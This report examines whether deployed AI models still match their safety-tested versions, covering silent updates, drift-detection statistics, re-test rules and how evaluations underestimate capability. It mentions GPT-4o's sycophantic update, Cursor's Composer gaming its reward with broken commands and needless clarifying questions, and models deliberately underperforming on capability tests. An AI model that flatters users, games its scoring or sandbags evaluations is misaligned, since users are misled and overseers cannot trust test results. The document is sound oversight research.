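Some differences between the tested version and the one in use are deliberate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Because METR had the final checkpoint, later training wasn't a concern, but it could learn little from the railfree version about the safeguards customers would meet. METR also noted that the prompts in its testing software could affect how often the model cheated, so a model with the same weights may behave differently under other prompts.

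### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the update, and the update with a new system prompt.

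Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, asked experienced staff to try the model, and gave it to a small group of users. The automated results looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the experienced staff said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

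The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One of them rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this combined effect.

OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about them. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it published system cards only for big new launches. The safety documents from GPT-4o's launch therefore described a version that ChatGPT users no longer had.

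Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. Most of these measures improve the test, and only the announcements help an outsider notice that an old assessment no longer describes the product.

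### Grok's system prompt

A company can also change what users get without retraining the model. In February 2025, Grok was reportedly instructed to ignore some criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. On 14 May, another change to the system prompt led Grok to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called this an unauthorised modification, and The Decoder (2025) pointed out that it had given the same explanation in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

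It happened again two months later, this time without a rogue employee. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Late on 7 July, the company also made a code update that accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the faulty code was live for 16 hours before the chatbot went offline.

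The published prompts were less helpful than xAI had intended. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the July episode was missing from the public history. Perhaps the old instructions entered through code that the GitHub page did not cover. Willison recommended that xAI update the page automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, since the manual process was clearly inadequate. Testers could have evaluated Grok's weights accurately at launch and still learned nothing about either episode.

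### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, which made the code worse. Anthropic had told users about the first change inside the product. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

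The complaints were about quality, not safety, but the case shows how easily testing can miss a problem that users encounter. The API, the interface that other companies' software calls, was unaffected, so an outsider who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of their sessions. The new line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop.

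Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. An outside assessor should likewise test through the app people use as well as through the API.

### An early study of drift

Concern about changing models goes back at least to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March but only 5 in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

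The last figure is misleading because by June GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed them, 70% of the programs worked, up from 52% in March. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed the prime number result because the original test contained only primes. It reported a test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost ability.

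Chen and colleagues later added composites and still found the drop to 51%. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including easy ones such as 16,450, which the March version could recognise as even.

OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the study is not evidence of silent updates. The critics' distinction between ability and behaviour is less reassuring for safety than for mathematics, because a model that keeps the same abilities but refuses fewer dangerous requests has become more dangerous.

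### How an outsider can detect a change

An auditor who can't see a model's weights can still check for changes by comparing its answers. The auditor sends a fixed set of prompts soon after the safety test, saves the replies, and later sends the same prompts again with the same settings. A model's output is partly random, so even an unchanged model will give somewhat different replies. The auditor therefore collects many replies and runs a two-sample test, which calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if nothing had changed.

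Suppose a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests in the first round and 92% a month later. The standard error measures how much the gap between two rounds typically varies by chance. The average refusal rate is 93.5%, so with *n* prompts per round the standard error is about √(0.935 × 0.065 × 2/*n*).

With 1,000 prompts per round, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the 3-point fall is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the same fall is only about 0.9 standard errors. Auditors commonly require about two standard errors, so they would miss the fall.

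They would be missing something important, because the share of harmful requests that the model answers has risen from 5% to 8%, an increase of 60%. Even with 1,000 prompts per round, a test would detect a true change of this size only a little over three-quarters of the time, since the sample might understate it. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 1,400 prompts per round. By the same calculation, GPT-4's drop from 21 to 5 answers in the 2023 study is about 3.4 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 is about 1.9 standard errors and could plausibly be chance.

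Frequent checks bring false alarms. An auditor who tests an unchanging model every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about 18 false alarms a year. It makes sense to repeat a test that signals a change before accusing anyone of changing the model.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Counting refusals can only reveal a change in refusals. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole text of the replies, so their method can also pick up changes that nobody thought to look for. The auditor collects replies from a trusted reference copy and from the service under test. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the two texts match, then calculates:

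difference = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If one model wrote all the replies, replies from different groups are as alike as replies from the same group, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the groups many times and recalculate it each time.

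In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. It always detected swaps between different models, except for some within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, which are addresses where a company serves a particular model. Nine companies ran these endpoints, all serving Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's versions. Perplexity's copy of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no audited company saw the results before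 publication.

A failed test shows that an endpoint is different, but not whether it is worse or less safe. The method also needs reference replies to compare against. With an open-weight model, the auditor can generate them by running the published weights. With a closed model, outsiders usually have only the service's own earlier replies, so they can show that it has changed since then but not that it ever matched the version the safety testers saw. Testers could fix this with little effort by saving a few thousand replies from the checkpoint they test and keeping the prompts secret so that nobody can prepare for them.

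### Cheaper and sharper tests

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that running Gao and colleagues' test every hour on GPT-4.1 would cost about $146 a year, while their own method would cost 14 cents. They send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the weights shifts these probabilities a little, and the method can detect a single step of further training.

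They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and some may reflect new hardware or server software.

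Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, supplied these probabilities. The method in a follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text. It looks for prompts where the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. With randomness set to the minimum, a tiny change to the model then makes one of the two answers disappear. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them: on 29 January the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

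A substitution is much harder to notice when only some requests go to a different model. This can happen by accident, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and took the company weeks to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines the deliberate case, in which a company quietly answers some requests with a cheaper model.

Honest companies also differ in their settings and system prompts, so a fair test has to tolerate those differences. Once the researchers allowed for them, Gao and colleagues' test could not detect that 10% of 200 requests had gone to a substitute. *API-TAIL*'s own method calculates how improbable each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, corrects for settings that shift all the replies together, and counts the remaining outliers. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16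 comparisons. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of those the method never detected the substitution. An assessor checking for silent updates most needs to tell successive versions of one model apart, so a partial rollout could easily go unnoticed.

Checking a reseller against the developer's official service is easier. *KBF* (2026) caught all 155 complete substitutions it tried, with no false alarms in 16 controls. But this assumes that the official service is running the version the safety testers examined.

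### Version records and their limits

A statistical test can show that something changed, but an outsider usually needs the company's records to learn what. The simplest record is a version identifier, a dated name for a snapshot that the company promises not to alter. Identifiers let researchers repeat an experiment and let companies specify exactly which model a system card describes. But users mostly have to trust the company to keep its promise, and companies eventually retire old snapshots. An identifier also usually identifies only the model. In the Claude Code case, the names Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 stayed accurate while the product around the models changed. A safety assessment needs an identifier for the whole configuration, including the system prompt, filters, router and default settings.

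A change log lists what the company altered and when. Together AI's log let outsiders confirm a suspected swap. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-4o had too little detail to be very useful, and xAI's published prompts omitted the relevant line. Logs are more reliable when the deployment software generates them automatically. Companies have good reason not to publish every detail of their filters, because attackers would read them too, but they could give the full log to a regulator or outside evaluator.

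The strongest record is a signed statement that links a test to a checkpoint. The tester calculates a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if even one digit of the file changes, and signs a statement of which tests that file went through and when. If the company keeps training the model, the hash will no longer match the one in the statement, and someone has to decide whether the change calls for a new test. Harmless compression also changes the hash, so the record should list every compressed copy the company serves.

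A matching hash proves that the company has the tested file, but not that its servers are using it. In principle, a company could attach a mathematical proof to each answer showing which model produced it, but generating these proofs is still far too slow for everyday use. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small language model. *DiFR* (2025) describes an approach that requires less computation, in which the auditor knows the random seed behind a reply, regenerates the reply on a trusted copy of the model, and compares the two. For a closed model, the auditor needs the company's cooperation, so this approach suits an official evaluator better than a customer.

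A dishonest company could also try to recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the tested version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think this would risk inconsistencies that others could detect, and that getting caught would hurt the company's reputation more than admitting to an update. Auditors can make their prompts harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and mixing the prompts with normal-looking requests. An evaluator with inside access could instead check the hashes on live servers at times the company doesn't choose.

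## Deciding when a changed model must be tested again

Version records can show that a model has changed since its safety test. But most changes are harmless, and nobody can repeat weeks of testing after each one. To protect the stability premise, a re-test rule has to specify how much change requires a new test and which earlier version to compare the model with.

### How models change after launch

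Developers make some changes without announcing them, but they also build products that are meant to keep changing. The most familiar method is further fine-tuning, which means training the released model on new examples and shipping the result under the same name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year.

A developer can also train a model on live use. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores usually come from simulated tasks, but they can come from customers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained Tab this way. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and each accepted or rejected suggestion counts as a score. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) gives Tab's traffic as more than 400 million requests a day.

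Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into scores, and adjusts the weights. It then runs its coding evaluations to make sure the new version is not significantly worse, and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions a day. In a live comparison, edits by the retrained Composer 1.5 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

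This evidence concerns the quality of a coding tool. Jackson and colleagues mention no test for dangerous abilities. Skipping such a test may be reasonable for a single small update, but a model that keeps getting better at fixing software may also be getting better at breaking into it.

Composer also picked up two unintended habits. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a low score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the scoring. Both problems were easy to correct, but a coding benchmark might not reveal a similar drift in how readily a model refuses dangerous requests.

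Stored memory changes a product without changing the weights. The software saves notes from earlier sessions and adds them to later prompts, so two customers who started with identical systems may have rather different ones after six months. Tests that start every session with an empty memory don't cover either customer's system.

In continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights as it worked, with no separate training rounds. Fully continual learning would leave no finished version to test. Cursor still updates Composer in cycles, and can evaluate the checkpoint saved in each cycle before anyone uses it.

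### How small steps escape a rule

Suppose a developer updates a model every month, and each update raises its score on a test of dangerous abilities by 2 points. The re-test rule requires a full assessment after a rise of 5 points. If the developer compares each version with the previous one, the rise is always 2 points, so the rule never requires an assessment. After a year, the score has risen by 24 points without a full assessment.

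If the developer instead compares each version with the last one that it fully tested, the rule requires a new full test at the third update, when the rise reaches 6. Each full test sets a new baseline, so the rule requires further tests at the sixth, ninth and twelfth updates.

| Update | Total rise since launch | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
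| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 (full test) |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 (full test) |
| 9 | 18 | 2 | 6 (full test) |
| 12 | 24 | 2 | 6 (full test) |

Measurement error is another reason not to compare neighbouring versions. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A monthly rise of 2 points could then easily be due to chance, whereas a rise of 6 points, about 2.8 standard errors, is unlikely to be.

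The baseline should move only after a full assessment. A developer that resets it after every quick check is back to comparing neighbours.

### Compute multiples and time limits

Anthropic's early policies had the most precise rule. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold in risky domains, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements.

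Effective compute expresses a performance gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced it, so it counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Because Anthropic measured from the last full assessment, small steps added up. If each update raised effective compute by 30%, the total would reach 3.7 times the baseline at the fifth update, and the sixth would trigger the rule at 4.8 times. Anthropic used calendar time for the six-month interval because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and better prompting.

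The time limit was originally three months. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that the delay had improved them. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. It also found that the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly or improved their methods. A strict limit on how old a test may get can therefore make the test worse, which weakens the ceiling premise.

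Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer uses either trigger. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

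The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The comparison also includes models that Anthropic analysed only in a system card. A series of releases might therefore never require an extra analysis if each has its own card and is only slightly better than the last. The regular reports limit how long that could continue.

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has followed a fixed testing schedule, but such a schedule can't respond to a sudden jump in capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant gains in Astra, which was still unreleased. The company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities. If the only rule had been to retest within six months, it might not have discovered this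 until the following year.

### The EU's one-third guideline

The EU also uses compute, but to decide who is responsible for a model that another company has modified. Under European Commission guidelines quoted by PYMNTS, the modifier becomes the new provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

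*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 by training the open weights of Kimi 2.5 further on a large collection of code and then applying reinforcement learning. If Cursor used more than a third of Kimi's original training compute, the guideline would indicate that Cursor is the provider of a new model in the EU, with duties limited to its modification.

The guideline is a poor substitute for a re-test rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, so it doesn't limit how much an original developer can retrain its own model. The threshold also measures the compute used to change a model, not how much the model's behavior changes. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute, and adding a memory needs no training at all. Unless the modifier has to add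 them up, twelve modifications that each use 5% of the original compute would also stay below the one-third threshold, even though they total 60%.

### Leaving the decision to the developer

Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly rely on their own judgement of whether a change is material. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model normally gets a full capability assessment before its first external deployment. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

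Google DeepMind checks for such gains after post-training runs by comparing the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. This is the right baseline because steady gains should eventually show up against it. But the framework doesn't specify how large a gain must be to count as material, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had missed one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework, also criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

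There is a reasonable case for using judgement rather than a fixed score threshold to decide when to retest a model. One model might gain 10 points on a general benchmark by getting better at translation, which hardly affects the risk of an attack. Another might gain 1 point by learning the one laboratory technique that novices usually get wrong. A fixed threshold would require a new test of the first model but not the second. Anthropic likewise dropped some of its specific testing requirements because new research had made them outdated.

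OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a less obvious problem with gradual improvement. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a developer that expects a gain of 2 points a month will not find any of its twelve monthly updates unexpected. The broader condition should still apply once the model nears a threshold, if somebody notices that it is close. The framework also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

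In May 2026 OpenAI added a time limit in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California and EU requirements. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception is risky because launches can be delayed while customers keep using the old model.

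Under this framework, capability scores are not the only reason to reassess a model. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI will also update the report if a serious incident materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, or if a new way of using the model or building it into OpenAI's systems does so. A model can therefore need a new assessment after it gains new permissions, even if its weights haven't changed.

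### Measuring the change directly

Outsiders could check a developer's judgement more easily if the rule depended on a measurement. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to measure how much a model has changed. A developer can test the altered model extensively and compare its behaviour with the original's. Or it can use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of fine-tuning data and compute, once experiments have established how well these predict a change in behaviour.

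For the direct comparison, the developer can look at scores for different abilities or at answers to individual questions. Individual answers can reveal changes that a total score hides. Two versions might both answer 70% of a biology test correctly, even though the newer one has learned laboratory methods and forgotten some taxonomy. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold, because they consider setting one a policy and legal decision. They also think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

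The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers already use lighter testing for incremental improvements, and that some monitor benchmarks that take few resources to run during training, looking for departures from the pattern of earlier models. It adds that an unexpectedly low score may also call for more testing, because the benchmark may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Large unexplained falls in scores, as well as rises, should therefore trigger a re-test.

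A model that already scores 97% on a test cannot rise by 5 points, so that test would never trigger the rule. The rule also covers only the abilities that somebody thought to measure. Thorough testing is also far slower than the fastest updates. At one checkpoint every five hours, a two-week assessment would span about 67 new versions of Composer. At that pace, a developer can run only automated tests on every version, so it would have to reserve the full assessment for an occasional snapshot and limit how far later versions may drift from that snapshot.

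### What the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer generally has to submit a new application when a software change could significantly alter the device's safety and effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its software every few months might have to apply each time.

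The alternative is a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA can authorise future modifications as part of the device's initial application. The FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. For an imaginary program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, they might contain the following:

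- **The planned modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the program on images from new brands of scanner.
- **The method for developing, validating and introducing them.** The manufacturer will test each new version on a fixed set of images that it never uses for training. The version must find at least 95% of collapsed lungs and raise no more false alarms than before.
- **An assessment of their impact.** Retraining for new scanners might make the program worse on old ones, so the test set includes images from both.

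The FDA reviews the plan once. At each later change, the manufacturer runs the agreed tests itself, and if the new version passes, the manufacturer can introduce it without a new submission. The ordinary rule applies to versions that fail and to changes the plan never described, such as teaching the program to look for tumours, because the plan does not cover them.

EU law has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after launch. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. A new purpose is harder to cover this way. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that becomes high-risk because somebody repurposes it for a high-risk area.

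### How far the medical approach carries over

A frontier developer could adopt the basic idea of agreeing on a method once and applying it to every version. This would suit routine work such as compressing a model, making it faster or reducing unnecessary refusals. Cursor already runs automated tests before each deployment of Composer. A change control plan would add safety tests and set the passing scores before anyone is waiting to ship a particular version.

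The analogy is weaker for predicting what an update will do. The X-ray program has one purpose, so a few numbers describe most of what matters about it. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and training that improves one ability may change others. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would arrive soon. Approving each kind of change separately would not solve the problem either, because the GPT-4o update became sycophantic through a combination of changes that had each looked helpful.

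Medical devices also face less deliberate misuse than chatbots, some of whose users spend weeks looking for a prompt that gets past the safeguards. And the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas under the frontier companies' own policies, the developer writes the re-test rule, applies it and judges the result.

A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore have to set limits on measured results, because nobody can reliably predict them from the type of change. At launch, the developer could list the routine updates that may ship after automated tests alone. It would set limits relative to the last fully tested version, such as a 5-point rise in any dangerous-ability score or a 3-point fall in refusals of harmful requests. An automated test with enough prompts can detect a fall of that size. The developer would also have to run a full assessment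 after six months, or if it added tools, widened the model's permissions or changed how it scores live use, regardless of the test results.

An outside evaluator should approve the limits and keep some of the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. The developer should keep the last fully tested version ready to run. If a model that updates every five hours exceeds a limit, the developer can return users to that version during the full assessment.

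## Estimating what a model will be able to do after the test

Returning users to the last fully tested version protects them only if that version can't do much more than it did in testing. This assumption, the ceiling premise, can fail even if the developer changes nothing.

Suppose testers in January give a model an hour to break into a simulated company network, and it fails. An attacker who gave it a whole day that month might have succeeded, which would mean the test missed an ability the model already had. Or the model might succeed only in August, after somebody writes a program that helps it keep track of long attacks, in which case the program would have added the ability without changing the model's weights.

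The distinction matters because better testing can find abilities that earlier tests missed, but a developer can allow for tools that arrive after the test only by adding a safety margin or setting an expiry date on the result.

### How tests miss ability

Testers can underestimate a model by mistaking a refusal for an inability, stopping the model too early, allowing it only one attempt, or withholding a tool that an attacker would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's 2024 finding that on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation (how testers draw out a model's abilities) changed the results much more than differences between model versions.

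Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sensibly recommends that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, including fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing power. But it concedes that testers can always find some further improvement, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough.

A model may also underperform on purpose, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites research in which models did this on tests of their abilities. It could become more common because models increasingly recognise tests, although a model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it. More elicitation is a partial check, because if a little extra training or prompting makes a score jump, the original score was misleading, whatever the cause.

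A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish it as a lower bound and disclose how they elicited it. "The model can't exploit this flaw" is much less informative than "the model failed in five attempts, with a command line and 2 million tokens per attempt".

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model gains from enhancements made after its initial training. It reviewed five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so the paper converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase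 training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

For example, suppose a model trained with 10²³ operations and given a web browser answers questions as well as a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations without one. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In one case, GPT-3.5 ran inside an agent program that explored several solutions and learned from failed attempts, and it beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on a set of programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain was more than 10. However, the agent program used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

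These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often limited to particular tasks. Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, had a gain above 20 in mathematics but didn't improve significantly at translation. The measure doesn't work when a tool makes something possible for the first time, because no amount of extra training lets a model without lab equipment mix chemicals.

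The numbers are now mostly of historical interest. One of the 2023 enhancements was prompting a model to think step by step, which current models do by default. Recent studies have looked more at how much computation a model uses during a task.

### What more computation buys

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may process on each task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with much higher caps, which AISI ran with the security company Irregular. On a subset of AISI's private hacking tasks, models solved about 8% only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The average run at the higher cap cost around $10, which a criminal could easily afford.

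AISI later measured how the token cap affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a given probability. In *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifted the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, without changing their weights. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to break into one of its simulated networks, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

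The effect varies widely by task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models larger budgets than published tests usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
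| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two coding benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench gained almost nothing even with a budget more than 600 times larger. The two big gains are imprecise, with a spread of ten or eleven points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

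Extra attempts raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 when it learned whether each answer was right. Hackers often get this feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit worked. A test that allows one attempt and gives no feedback may therefore seriously understate a model's danger in cybersecurity, while giving a much less distorted estimate of how well it answers medical questions.

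Most of these gains reflect ability the models already had, which testers could have found by paying for more tokens but would have missed with a low cap. But a token budget that most attackers can't afford at launch may be cheap a year later, so falling prices can let people do more with a model even if nobody invents a new tool. AISI also couldn't separate the effect of its scaffolding, software that let the models keep track of more of their earlier work, from the models' own ability to use a large budget.

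Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improved with longer thinking, but only up to about the maximum length they had practised in training. Tillman thinks that within the past year developers have started building models that keep improving well beyond that point, at least in some fields. If he is right, testers can't find the limit of a model's abilities by matching the conditions of its training. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

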